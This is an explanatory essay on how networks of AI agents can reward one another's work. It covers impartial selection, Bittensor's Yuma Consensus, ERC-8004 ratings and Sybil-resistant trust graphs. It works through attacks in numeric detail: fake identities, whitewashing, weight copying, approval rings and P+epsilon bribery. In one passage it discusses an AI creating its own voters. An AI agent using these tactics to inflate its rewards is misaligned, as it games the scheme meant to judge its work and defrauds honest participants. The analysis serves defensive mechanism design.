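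Another of their theorems shows that if an impartial rule uses only the number of nominations each agent receives, and not who made them, it must choose the same winner every time. To avoid this, the system has to record who nominated whom, although it could keep those records secret from the agents. The rule that pays 10 tokens times the fraction of approvals also uses only the counts, but it avoids the problem because it pays each agent separately and does not have to choose between them.

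In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) studied networks where agents may approve any number of others and the rule must select a fixed number $k$ of them. They proved that every impartial rule that doesn't use chance will sometimes select only agents with no approvals, even though another agent has some. For example, suppose the rule selects a single winner, two agents approve each other, and nobody else approves anyone. At least one of the two must lose. If that agent withdraws its approval, it becomes the only one with any support, but impartiality means that it still can't win. The result holds even when the rule selects everyone except one agent.

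Randomness helps considerably. Alon and colleagues randomly divide the agents into two groups and count each group's approvals only for candidates in the other. On average, the selected agents together receive at least a quarter as many approvals as the $k$ most popular agents. With more groups, the rule gets close to the best possible total as $k$ grows. In *Optimal Impartial Selection*, Fischer and Klimm later found a random rule for selecting a single winner that guarantees half of the maximum, which is the most any impartial rule can guarantee.

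These guarantees describe the worst case, which for the two-group rule is a network containing just one approval. The rule would usually do better in a network where agents approve often. A more serious limit is that impartial rules protect only against agents acting alone. Alon and colleagues show that a rule that also gives no pair of agents a joint reason to lie can do little better than choosing at random.

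The theory also assumes that each agent cares only about its own reward. In one study covered by Olckers and Walsh, entrepreneurs favoured friends and family when reporting on who should get a loan. Agents with the same owner would have a similar motive to approve one another, and an impartial rule would not stop them. Olckers and Walsh also suggest that complicated rules can discourage manipulation because people struggle to find the best lie. Complexity may offer little protection against software that can simulate the rule thousands of times.

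### Limiting the effect of bad scores

An impartial rule can still let one careless or malicious approver do a lot of damage. Statisticians measure this with the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of bad inputs that can move a result arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because one extreme enough value can move it anywhere, however many other values there are. The median's is about one half. A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the values at each end before averaging the rest, and its breakdown point is roughly that share.

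Suppose nine peers score a job from 0 to 1. Honest peers give it 0.2 and dishonest ones give it 1. The trimmed mean here drops the two highest and two lowest scores.

| Dishonest peers | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 of 9 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 4 of 9 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

These scores are capped, so each liar moves the mean by less than 0.1. The mean is far more dangerous when approvals are uncapped, as with tips. The mean is the easiest rule to compute, and ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agents discussed later, uses on-chain averages.

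With yes-or-no approvals, the median is a majority vote. A version of the ten-agent scheme could pay 10 tokens to any agent that at least five of its nine peers approve, and nothing to the rest. This rule is still impartial, and it gives a stronger incentive to work if approvers make independent mistakes, because a majority is more reliable than a single approver. When each approver is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. Good work then earns 9.6 tokens more than slacking on average, compared with 6 under the rule that pays by the fraction of approvals. At 60% accuracy the differences are 4.7 and 2 tokens, so only the majority rule makes up for the 4 tokens of effort.

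That advantage disappears if the approvers are copies of one model that make the same mistakes. At 60% accuracy, their majority is also right only 60% of the time, and good work again earns just 2 tokens more. A majority rule also ignores a correct minority, whereas the mean gives it some weight. An agent one approval short of a majority would gain 10 tokens from one more approval, compared with 1.1 under the mean, so it could afford a much larger bribe.

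### How Bittensor combines scores

Bittensor, the network in which validators score the work of miners, combines elements of the mean and the median in a rule called *Yuma Consensus*. It weights validators by *stake*, the tokens that they and their supporters have deposited. Each of the network's markets, or *subnets*, runs the calculation separately. *Bittensor Protocol* gives the formulas. If $S_i$ is validator $i$'s share of the stake and $W_{ij}$ is its score for miner $j$, the steps are:

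1. For each miner, the network finds the highest score level $\bar W_j$ that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded.
2. It reduces any score above that level to $\bar W_j$, which Bittensor calls *clipping*.
3. It multiplies each clipped score by the validator's stake and adds up the results to get the miner's rating $R_j$.
4. It divides the miners' tokens in proportion to their ratings, so miner $j$ gets the share $M_j = R_j / \sum_k R_k$.

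Suppose five validators hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the stake, and give a miner scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Validators with only 30% of the stake gave a score above 0.5, while validators with 75% gave at least 0.5. The network therefore clips the 0.9 to 0.5.

| Validator | Stake | Score | Clipped score | Stake × clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.150 |
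| B | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| C | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| D | 15% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.060 |
| E | 10% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.040 |

The miner's rating is 0.475. Without clipping it would be 0.595, so A's inflated score would have raised it by a quarter.

Clipping only lowers scores. If A scores the miner at 0 instead, only 45% of the stake supports a score of 0.5, so the clipping level falls to 0.4 and the rating drops to 0.28. A large minority therefore can't inflate a miner's rating much but can cut it severely. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* accurately describes clipping as protection against mistaken or collusive over-scoring.

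Yuma Consensus relies on the payment of validators to discourage scores that are too low. That payment has three more steps:

1. The network blends each original score with its clipped version, using a penalty factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde W_{ij} = (1-\beta)\,W_{ij} + \beta \min(W_{ij}, \bar W_j)$$

2. It gives each validator a *bond* with the miner, equal to that validator's share of all the stake-weighted blended scores. The bond changes gradually. With a smoothing factor $\alpha$ of 0.1, for example, a new bond is 10% the latest share and 90% the previous bond.
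3. It pays validator $i$ the share $\sum_j B_{ij} M_j$ of the validators' tokens, where $B_{ij}$ is its bond with miner $j$.

Validators therefore earn most by giving high scores early and consistently to miners that the rest of the network also comes to rate highly. If validator A scores a successful miner at 0, its bond with that miner shrinks and A loses income. However, A might still gain overall if it secretly owns a competing miner.

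The penalty factor $\beta$ determines whether exaggerating a score earns more bonds. If $\beta$ is 1, A's score of 0.9 earns it 31.6% of the new bonds with the miner, the same as a score of 0.5 would. If $\beta$ is 0.5, it earns 39.3%, and with no penalty it earns 45.4%.

Miners don't score anyone, so they can't use scores to affect their own pay. Each validator, however, helps set the consensus that determines its income, and validators with more stake have more influence over it. Bittensor claims that the mechanism withstands attack as long as a majority of the stake is honest. This threshold is the median's breakdown point measured in stake instead of people, so the protection depends on how many people control half of the stake.

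### Who controls the stake

*Bittensor Protocol* examined 6.7 million records from 121,567 wallets in all 64 active subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. Concentration was lower in larger and older subnets.

These figures include miners, who don't need a large stake to do their job, so they overstate how concentrated stake is among the judges. Among validators alone, the top 1% still had an average of 65% of the stake. The number of people in control could be higher or lower than the number of wallets, since one person can own several wallets and many people can place their stake behind one validator.

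The study also found that rewards followed stake more closely than performance:

| | Correlation of stake with reward | Correlation of performance with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

*Bittensor Protocol* concludes that the network pays for economic power more than for quality. For validators, this follows from the formulas, which multiply every score by stake. The result for miners is harder to interpret, because a miner's own stake doesn't appear in the formula for its reward. Miners that earn a lot may leave their earnings on deposit, which would also make stake correlate with reward. The performance measure is also weak evidence of quality, because it records how far validators agree about a miner, or how closely a validator follows the consensus, without checking against ground truth.

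The study tested several changes by recalculating past results. Basing 20% of a miner's rating on the performance measure raised the correlation between performance and reward by only 0.035. Basing the entire rating on it raised the correlation by 0.36 but nearly eliminated the link between stake and reward. To prevent a few wallets from taking control, the study recommends ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile. In the recalculation, this cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But the recalculation assumes that owners wouldn't respond, and a large owner could evade the cap by dividing its stake among many wallets.

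All of this data predates a February 2025 upgrade that changed how Bittensor values its subnets, so concentration may be different now. Bittensor's *Implementation of the Yuma Consensus Epoch*, last updated in August 2026, still describes the same basic calculation, which uses stake-weighted consensus to rate miners and bonds to pay validators. The main change is to how bonds adjust. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes a newer version that gives each pair of validator and miner its own smoothing factor, instead of using one factor for all bonds.

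### Validators that copy scores

Paying validators for agreement gives them a reason to copy. If scores are public, a validator can calculate the stake-weighted median and submit it as its own score without examining any work. Bittensor acknowledges that copiers can earn more per token staked than honest validators, because an honest validator sometimes disagrees with the others. A validator that is right 80% of the time will match a perfectly accurate consensus on only 80% of jobs, while a copier will match it every time.

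Copying also weakens the consensus. Suppose four of the nine approvers in the ten-agent scheme copy the majority verdict of the other five. The records still show nine verdicts, but only five approvers judged for themselves, so three mistaken ones are enough to produce a wrong result. Bittensor's *Weight Copying* lists the same two harms: copiers take rewards meant for validators that do real work, and fewer validators check the miners.

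Bittensor's main remedy is *commit-reveal*. Validators submit encrypted scores, and the network decrypts and uses them only after a delay, so a copier can see only old scores. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*, a guide to the version launched in December 2024, explains that each subnet's owner sets the delay. Bittensor has also introduced *liquid alpha*, which varies how fast bonds adjust so that copiers fall further behind.

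One of Bittensor's guides claims that commit-reveal makes copying impossible, but *Weight Copying* claims only that it reduces the rewards for copying. The weaker claim is more plausible, because old scores remain useful to copiers unless miners' performance changes. Suppose the previous round's consensus was correct, 95% of agents in a network do work of the same quality as in that round, and an honest approver that examines the new work is right 80% of the time. An approver that copied the previous round's verdicts would be right 95% of the time. A longer delay before scores are revealed would help, but it would also postpone the rewards that are meant to influence the agents.

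A peer-approval network could hide verdicts in the same way until all approvers had submitted theirs. It could also pay approvers using a rule that subtracts agreement on unrelated jobs, but this would still reward an approver that could see and copy the other verdicts.

### Rewarding broad support

Some schemes make approvers pay for their approval, as with the tips that agents send through Kudos. Adding up the payments would let one rich supporter outweigh many poorer ones. *Quadratic funding*, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018 for financing public goods, gives more weight to the number of supporters. If agent $i$ contributes $c_{ij}$ tokens to agent $j$, then $j$ receives

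$$F_j = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_{ij}}\right)^2$$

A central fund pays the difference between this amount and the total contributed. If nine agents each contribute 1 token to a tenth agent, it receives (9 × √1)² = 81 tokens, of which 72 come from the fund. If a single agent contributes 9 tokens, the recipient gets (√9)² = 9, and the fund adds nothing.

The formula depends on knowing who the contributors are. An owner with 9 tokens and nine accounts can send 1 token from each account to its own agent, which then receives 81. In general, splitting a contribution equally among $m$ accounts multiplies the payout by $m$. Distinct agents can also exploit the formula by agreeing to contribute to one another.

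A real fund is limited, so a network would usually have to scale payments down to fit it. This brings back the flaw in the original ten-agent scheme, because each token an agent contributes to a competitor leaves that agent less of the fund.

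## Keeping out fake identities

A single party can defeat any rule that gives each account a vote by opening more accounts. Suppose that in the ten-agent scheme nine agents work well and the tenth slacks. The slacker opens ten extra accounts, which approve only its job. Its original account still approves the nine good jobs, so the good workers have 81 approvals between them and the slacker has 10. It earns 100 × 10/91 = 11 tokens for no effort, whereas honest work would have left it with 6.

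This is a *Sybil attack*, named after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. With $m$ fake approvers, the slacker earns $100m/(81+m)$ tokens, so 100 of them earn it about 55. With 145, each good worker's pay falls just below the 4 tokens its effort costs, so good work is no longer worthwhile.

Impartial rules don't protect against fake accounts. Suppose the scheme pays each account 10 tokens times the fraction of its peers that approve, and the slacker's 11 accounts each submit a bad job and approve only one another. Each of these accounts gets 10 of 19 possible approvals, so together they earn 58 tokens. The nine honest agents get 8 approvals each, from one another, and earn 4.2 tokens each. Under the majority rule, the slacker's accounts collect 110 tokens and the honest agents get nothing. The median doesn't help either, because it resists only a dishonest minority of accounts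 and the slacker owns the majority.

Weighting votes by stake, as Bittensor does, removes the gain from splitting a stake across accounts, because ten accounts with a tenth of the stake each have the same influence as one account with all of it. But it also makes influence depend on wealth.

When a commenter raised this objection to ozb's proposal, ozb compared an AI that creates its own voters to a parody of a politician who favours immigration to win the immigrants' votes. ozb's one reason for optimism was that creating voters would not be a valid strategy in the training simulation, though ozb wanted to think about it more. This reason is weak because agents that never had the option in training have not learned to refuse it, and opening an account on a real network may take one line of code.

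### Shedding a bad record

Fake identities also let an agent with a bad record abandon its name and come back as a newcomer, which researchers call *whitewashing*. Because of this threat, the monitoring scheme of Alechina and colleagues doesn't fine offenders.

If a network treats newcomers better than known cheats, the cheats will rejoin under new names. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed a game in which players repeatedly meet random partners and can change their names whenever they like. Players can still cooperate a lot if newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with bad treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium can sustain much more cooperation than this one.

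An entry fee can replace the bad treatment of newcomers. In the ten-agent scheme, work that merely looks good nets 9 tokens a round and good work nets 6. If the network takes $T$ rounds to discover and ban a faker, one that keeps returning under new names pays the fee every $T$ rounds, while an honest agent pays it once. Over the long run, faking therefore earns less than good work if the fee is more than $3T$. If discovery takes one round, a fee slightly above 3 tokens is enough, and an honest newcomer earns it back in its first round. If discovery takes ten rounds, the fee has to exceed 30 tokens, which is five rounds of an honest agent's net pay. Friedman and Resnick point out that fees also shut out players who expect to earn little.

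They also suggest a free pseudonym that nobody can replace. A trusted body would issue one to each participant, using encryption so that it could not tell which pseudonym belonged to whom. This would prevent whitewashing without charging newcomers, but the trusted body would have to know who had already received one.

### Why a network has to start from someone it trusts

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) argued that a network can almost never rule out fake identities unless a central authority vouches for each identity. The network could require every account to solve a computing puzzle, but the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member. A party with 100 times that member's computing power can then pass as 100 members. If accounts don't all solve the puzzle at the same time, one machine can pass as any number of members. Letting members vouch for newcomers also fails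 once an attacker has enough accounts to meet the vouching requirement alone.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that fake identities can exploit any symmetric reputation rule that ever gives members different scores. A rule is *symmetric* if it depends only on the pattern of who trusts whom, so that renaming the members changes nothing. Counting approvals is symmetric. An attacker can copy the whole network by creating one fake for every real member, with the same approvals among the fakes. Because the copy has the same pattern as the original, the fake version of the top-ranked agent scores as high as the real one.

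An asymmetric rule measures trust from a particular starting point, such as the member who is asking or a few accounts that the operator knows to be honest. *EigenTrust*, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed for file-sharing networks in 2003, uses trusted accounts called seeds. Let $c_{ij}$ be the share of member $i$'s trust that goes to member $j$, and let $p_j$ be $j$'s share of the seed weight, which is zero for ordinary members. The network repeats this update until the scores settle:

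$$t_j^{\text{new}} = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

Approval from a highly rated member therefore counts for more, and in each round a fraction $a$ of all trust returns to the seeds.

In an example with one seed, S, and $a$ set to 0.2, S divides its trust equally between agents A and B. A trusts only S. B gives three-quarters of its trust to S and, by mistake, a quarter to M, which does bad work. If M trusts only S, M's score settles at 0.043 out of a total of 1. If M instead creates a fake identity, F, and the two trust only each other, M's score rises to 0.101 and F gets 0.081. The attacker's share has then more than quadrupled, to 0.18. Adding a thousand more fakes raises neither M's score nor the attacker's total, because the same amount of trust still enters through B.

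Without seeds ($a = 0$), trust would keep entering the loop between M and F and never leave, until the attacker had all of it. With seeds, the attacker still gains from the first fake identity, but adding more brings no further gain.

### Capping fakes with maximum flow

Scoring agents by maximum flow removes even that gain. Each member limits how much it trusts another, and these limits act like pipe capacities. An agent's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the member asking for the score.

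Suppose S asks about C, a good worker, and about M. The capacities are:

- from S: 10 to A and 10 to B
- from A: 8 to C and 2 to M
- from B: 4 to C and 3 to M
- among M and its fakes: 1,000 in every direction

C's score is 8 + 4 = 12. M's is 2 + 3 = 5, because everything that reaches M or its fakes must pass through one of two pipes, with capacities of 2 and 3. M can add any number of fakes and have them trust one another without limit, and its score will still be 5. To raise its score, M has to persuade an honest member to place more trust in M or one of its fakes.

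However, this cap applies to each account separately. Each fake can also have a score of 5, so a scheme that paid every account 1 token per unit of flow would pay M and 100 fakes a total of 505 tokens. To limit the total, the network has to send all payments through the pipes together, so that paying one fake leaves less capacity for the others.

Maximum flow also doesn't stop an agent from lowering a rival's score. B can cut C's score from 12 to 8 by withdrawing its trust, which matters if the network shares out a fixed pool of tokens. If nobody trusts an honest newcomer yet, its score is zero, the same as an isolated fake's.

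### An open registry in practice

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agents, leaves these defences to others. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can rate it except its registered owner or operator, who can get around the restriction by using a second account. The standard warns that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to fakes and requires anyone requesting a summary to choose which reviewers to count. It relies on outside services for more sophisticated scoring.

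For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to May 13. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. Registrations had passed 550,000 by October, according to another 2026 paper on agent markets.

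| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's average past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as fake | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a trustworthy score, and ERC-8004's average met none of them.

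The first is that ratings measure the same thing on the same scale. Reviewers can enter almost any number and attach any label. Under the label "review", some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others used 0 to 100. On Base, 764 entries were above 100, and nearly all of those recorded revenue.

A score should also withstand a minority of bad inputs, but a plain average has a breakdown point of zero. If an agent has $n$ ratings averaging $m$, one new rating can move the average to any target $\tau$:

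$$v^* = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that to zero, and the contract accepts values as low as −10³⁸. Limiting ratings to a maximum $v_{\max}$ prevents this, but an attacker can still submit several top ratings. The number needed to raise the average to $\tau$ is

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n(\tau - m)}{v_{\max} - \tau} \right\rceil$$

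An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. Most agents had so few ratings that the median agent needed only one rating of 100, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer.

The third condition is that each rating reflects a real interaction. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Because reviewers might have paid without saying so, the researchers searched Base for the kind of payment agents commonly make in USDC, a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency. Only 6.2% of reviewers had sent one to anybody. This check would miss a reviewer that paid in some other way, but it also counted payments to agents the reviewer never rated.

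Finally, manipulation should cost an attacker more than they can gain from it. The costs in the table include only the network fees for submitting ratings. On Base, agents whose payments the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70, which is 259 times the median cost of an attack. The comparison uses agents' total earnings, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would make from a better score.

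### What the funding flag proves

The flag for fake reviewers relies on shared funding. A new account needs cryptocurrency to pay network fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funder, then that funder's first funder, and grouped reviewers whose funding came from the same source, including across blockchains.

Accounts that share a funding source are financially connected, but they may not be under common control. An exchange that sends withdrawals from one account may be the first funder of thousands of unrelated customers. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts, but many exchange accounts are not. A platform may also set up accounts for its users. The study found a platform account on Base that had registered 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. The paper calls the flagged groups "candidate"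 campaigns, which describes them better than the "coordinated Sybil behavior" in its abstract. The percentages can also mislead when the numbers are small. On BSC, 59.2% of reviewers is 45 accounts.

Behaviour gives stronger evidence in some cases. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts through a single contract. Each account gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction. They are unlikely to be 80 independent customers. The funding flag alone would probably have missed them because a contract supplied the money, so the flag can undercount fakes as well as overcount them. On BSC, one group of 20 accounts wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them.

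Even definite coordination between reviewers doesn't show that their ratings were false or intended to flatter. Among agents that kept some ratings after the removal, flagged reviewers had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BSC. The study didn't test whether anybody lost money by relying on the scores, but it does show that most of the approval on BSC and Base came from accounts that can't be assumed to be independent.

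### Making fakes pay honest members

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, tried to rate agents by treating payments as signs of trust, without asking for approvals. The researchers, most of them at Circle, the company that issues USDC, collected records of 66 million payments between buyers and providers of online services for agents. The payments covered 157 days and 16 blockchains and totalled $6.1 million, with a median of $0.01.

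Anduin gives each buyer its own ratings. It starts from providers the buyer has already paid, finds *co-users* that paid the same providers, and rates the other providers those co-users paid. Trust flows along this route, and the amounts paid limit how much can flow. An attacker loses only network fees when its fake buyers pay its own provider. To become co-users, though, the fakes must also pay a provider the real buyer has paid, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker that spends $m$ dollars on such payments can't give its provider a rating above $m$, however many fakes it creates.

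They tested three versions of maximum flow. Suppose a buyer has paid provider P $4. One co-user has paid P and a new provider $8 each, and another has paid them $1 each. Plain maximum flow rates the new provider at 4, because the buyer's own $4 limits the total. The summed version applies that limit to each co-user separately and gives 4 + 1 = 5. The pooled version multiplies the limit by the number of co-users and lets them share it, which gives 8.

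The test used 813 buyers that later paid an established provider for the first time. The researchers checked how often each rule had ranked that provider first, and calculated what an attacker would have to spend to get its own provider ranked first, or in the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

| Basis of the rating | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of top place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
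| Amount co-users spent | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Pooled flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Pooled flow predicted choices about as well as counting co-users and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. Plain flow has the strictest cap but often gave several providers the same score, so it ranked them poorly. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the preceding 90 days. Attacking a single rich buyer is much cheaper. Reaching the top of the largest buyer's ranking cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

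The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays. An attacker could break this assumption by first selling the buyer a cheap, genuine service. The attacker's fake identities could then pay that service, and the money would go straight back to the attacker. The test also measured whether a rule predicted what buyers chose next, not whether they chose well.

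Keeping out fake identities also makes honest newcomers invisible. A new buyer gets no ratings until it has paid somebody, and a new provider has no rating until a co-user pays it. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting new buyers on a curated list, which brings back a central authority. Most accounts in the data were close to newcomers. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 made another payment in the following 30 days.

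### Limiting what fakes can take

Instead of rating agents more accurately, a network can limit how much its members stand to lose to fakes. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, do this with a trust graph in which each payment uses up capacity:

1. A buyer that wants to pay a provider finds a route with enough spare capacity.
2. A smart contract checks the route, transfers the money and reserves that capacity, so no other payment can use it.
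3. If the buyer is satisfied, the contract releases the capacity and adds a direct connection from buyer to provider, equal to the amount paid. If the buyer is dissatisfied, the reserved capacity disappears for good. A neutral verdict, or none before the deadline, simply releases it.

If honest agents have two connections into a group of fakes, each with a capacity of 10, their total exposure to the group is at most 20. All the fakes share that 20, which solves the problem of separate caps. In tests with up to 10,000 fakes, exposure stayed at the cap, while under policies that added up everyone's feedback it grew in proportion to the number of fakes.

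The limit applies to losses at any one moment, not to total losses over time. If buyers don't notice bad work before the deadline, the capacity comes back and the same provider can cheat them again. If they are pleased with it, capacity grows. The agent in the ten-agent scheme whose work looks good but isn't would therefore gain trust with every sale. Fake buyers can also leave bad feedback, which destroys capacity between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by capping the length of routes. With at most ten connections per route, an attacker can destroy no more than 9 units of capacity for each unit it has paid to honest agents.

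A new provider can buy its first connection from a trusted account, at a price equal to the capacity it receives. For example, it pays a nonrefundable $5 to be eligible for $5 of purchases at a time. Fake accounts pay the same rate, so splitting the fee among many of them gains nothing.

Honest agents also lose business when the network can't find a route for a payment. On a graph of 1,055 agents built from real Ethereum transactions, AgentValve accepted between 13% and 50% of requested payments, depending on the limits on the length and number of routes. The graph didn't have enough capacity for 44% of the requests, whatever the limits. On a much denser artificial graph of 8,192 agents, AgentValve accepted every payment under the loosest limits. The simplest payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 to process on Ethereum, at least four times the median payment of $0.01 that Ramji and colleagues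 observed, so small jobs would need a cheaper blockchain.

### Deposits and verified owners

A deposit for each account makes fakes expensive without a trust graph. In the ten-agent scheme, a good worker that adds one fake approver raises its pay from 10 tokens to 11. That gain disappears only if keeping an account open costs at least 1 token a round. A one-off fee isn't enough, because a fake that lasts long enough will earn it back.

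A refundable deposit costs its owner whatever the tokens could otherwise have earned. If that is 1% a round, the deposit has to be 100 tokens, or ten rounds of an honest agent's pay. The honest agent bears this cost too, so it nets 5 tokens a round instead of 6. It also needs 100 tokens before it can start, which is impossible if newcomers begin with none, as Kash and colleagues recommend. The operator could let newcomers work first and withhold their pay until it covered the deposit, but the newcomers would then have to cover the cost of ten rounds of effort themselves. The operator can also confiscate deposits as a punishment, as discussed later.

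The most direct defence is to verify who owns each agent and count approvals by owner. If the slacker's ten fakes all belong to its owner, and nobody can approve their own agents, the slacker earns nothing. Bans can also apply to the owner, which prevents whitewashing. Binding tokens to an agent, as Chaffer proposes, doesn't prevent whitewashing by itself, because the owner can start another agent with a clean record.

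Verification requires someone to issue credentials, and honest newcomers must get one and give up some privacy. People without accepted documents can't join. Ramji and colleagues add that credentials designed for people work poorly for software, and that knowing who runs an agent doesn't show how good its work is. A company with several subsidiaries might qualify as several owners, while a platform that hosts agents for a thousand customers might count as one.

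Xiong and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute that requires no documents, in which the network treats accounts with a common funding source as one party and limits their combined influence. This would penalise accounts that are flagged by mistake. Honest newcomers who bought their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange could have to share a single vote, while an attacker could avoid the limit by funding its fakes from different places. Verified identity is harder to evade, although an attacker can still pay real people for the use of their credentials. In the ten-agent scheme, ten borrowed identities earn 11 tokens a round, so the attacker could pay each lender half a token and keep 6, as much as it would earn by working.

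## Stopping collusion, vote trading and bribery

Verifying who owns each agent stops one party from voting many times, but ten real owners can still agree that their agents will help one another. Suppose that in the ten-agent scheme $k$ agents slack and approve only each other, while the rest work well and approve honestly. Each member of this *approval ring* gets $k-1$ approvals and each honest agent gets $9-k$. If the scheme splits its 100 tokens in proportion to approvals, a ring member earns

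$$\frac{100(k-1)}{k(k-1)+(10-k)(9-k)}$$

An agent nets 6 tokens when everyone is honest, so agents gain from joining a ring only if they net more than that. The table compares proportional sharing with the two impartial rules described earlier. One pays 10 tokens times the fraction of peers that approve, and the other pays 10 tokens if at least five peers approve.

| Ring members | Proportional sharing | Fraction of peers | Majority of peers |
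|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 11.9 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 7 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 10 |

Four slackers are enough under proportional sharing, six under the majority rule and seven under the fraction rule.

A ring of four is unstable, though, because a member that left, worked well and approved honestly would net 8.5 tokens instead of 7.1. In a ring of five, each member earns 10 tokens and would net only 7.9 by leaving, so the ring can last without threats or side payments.

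Members of a ring can also do good work. Under proportional sharing, four good workers that approved only one another would net 9.6 tokens each. Their approvals would all be accurate, and they would cheat only by withholding approval from outsiders. Impartial rules remove the gain from withholding it.

### Bribes that cost nothing

An agent without allies can try to buy approval, which is surprisingly cheap if the scheme pays approvers for siding with the majority. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) explains a way to do this, which he credits to Andrew Miller. It targets SchellingCoin, a scheme in which people vote on a fact and everyone in the majority receives a reward, $P$.

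Suppose an agent has slacked, and each of its nine approvers earns 1 token for a verdict that matches the majority's. The slacker promises 1.1 tokens to every approver that approves its job, but only if the majority disapproves. If the majority approves, it pays nothing. An approver then earns:

| | Most others disapprove | Most others approve |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproving | 1 | 0 |
| Approving, with no bribe on offer | 0 | 1 |
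| Approving, with the bribe on offer | 1.1 | 1 |

Once the bribe is offered, an approver earns more by approving, whichever way most of the others vote. If the other eight split evenly, its own vote decides the majority, so it earns 1 either way. All nine therefore approve, and the slacker owes them nothing. The approvers don't have to believe that the attack will work, because the slacker carries the risk of failure.

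At most four of the nine approvers can be in the minority, so the slacker needs only 4.4 tokens to cover its promise. It keeps those tokens and earns 10 more for a job it did badly.

Peer prediction is also open to bribery. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, when 90% of jobs are good, a guaranteed bribe of slightly more than 0.24 tokens would persuade an approver to approve a job it reads as bad.

Approvers who are offered a bribe have to trust the briber's promise to pay, but a smart contract can make that promise binding. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working contracts for bribing the validators that run Ethereum. One buys votes for a competing version of the blockchain, another pays validators to leave, and a third sells influence over the network's random numbers. The paper calculates an optimal bribe for leaving of 9.23 ETH, about $34,000, per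 validator. If a network published its approvals, bribers could automate payment in the same way.

### Making bribery more expensive

One defence against bribery is to let the next round of voters decide who deserved a reward in the current round. The briber would then have to corrupt every later round too. Buterin found two flaws. A briber could pay everyone in some distant round regardless of the result, which would lead voters in all the earlier rounds to expect the corrupt side to win. Voters also care less about distant rewards, so the briber has to commit only a finite sum, though a large one.

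Under Paul Sztorc's simpler proposal, voters put down deposits, and those in the minority lose more of their deposit the closer the vote is. Suppose each approver deposits 20 tokens and loses them all in a 5–4 vote. The slacker must then promise each approver more than 21 tokens, and it needs just over 84 to cover four of them. But the slacker still pays nothing if the attack succeeds, so the deposits only keep out bribers without much capital. The deposits also put honest approvers at risk, since four that correctly spotted a flaw the other five missed would lose theirs.

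Voters might instead coordinate against the briber. A bare majority could vote truthfully and collect the reward while the rest voted falsely and collected the bribe. But the bribe is larger than the reward, so each voter would rather take the bribe. Enough of them switch to make the false answer win, and then nobody gets the bribe.

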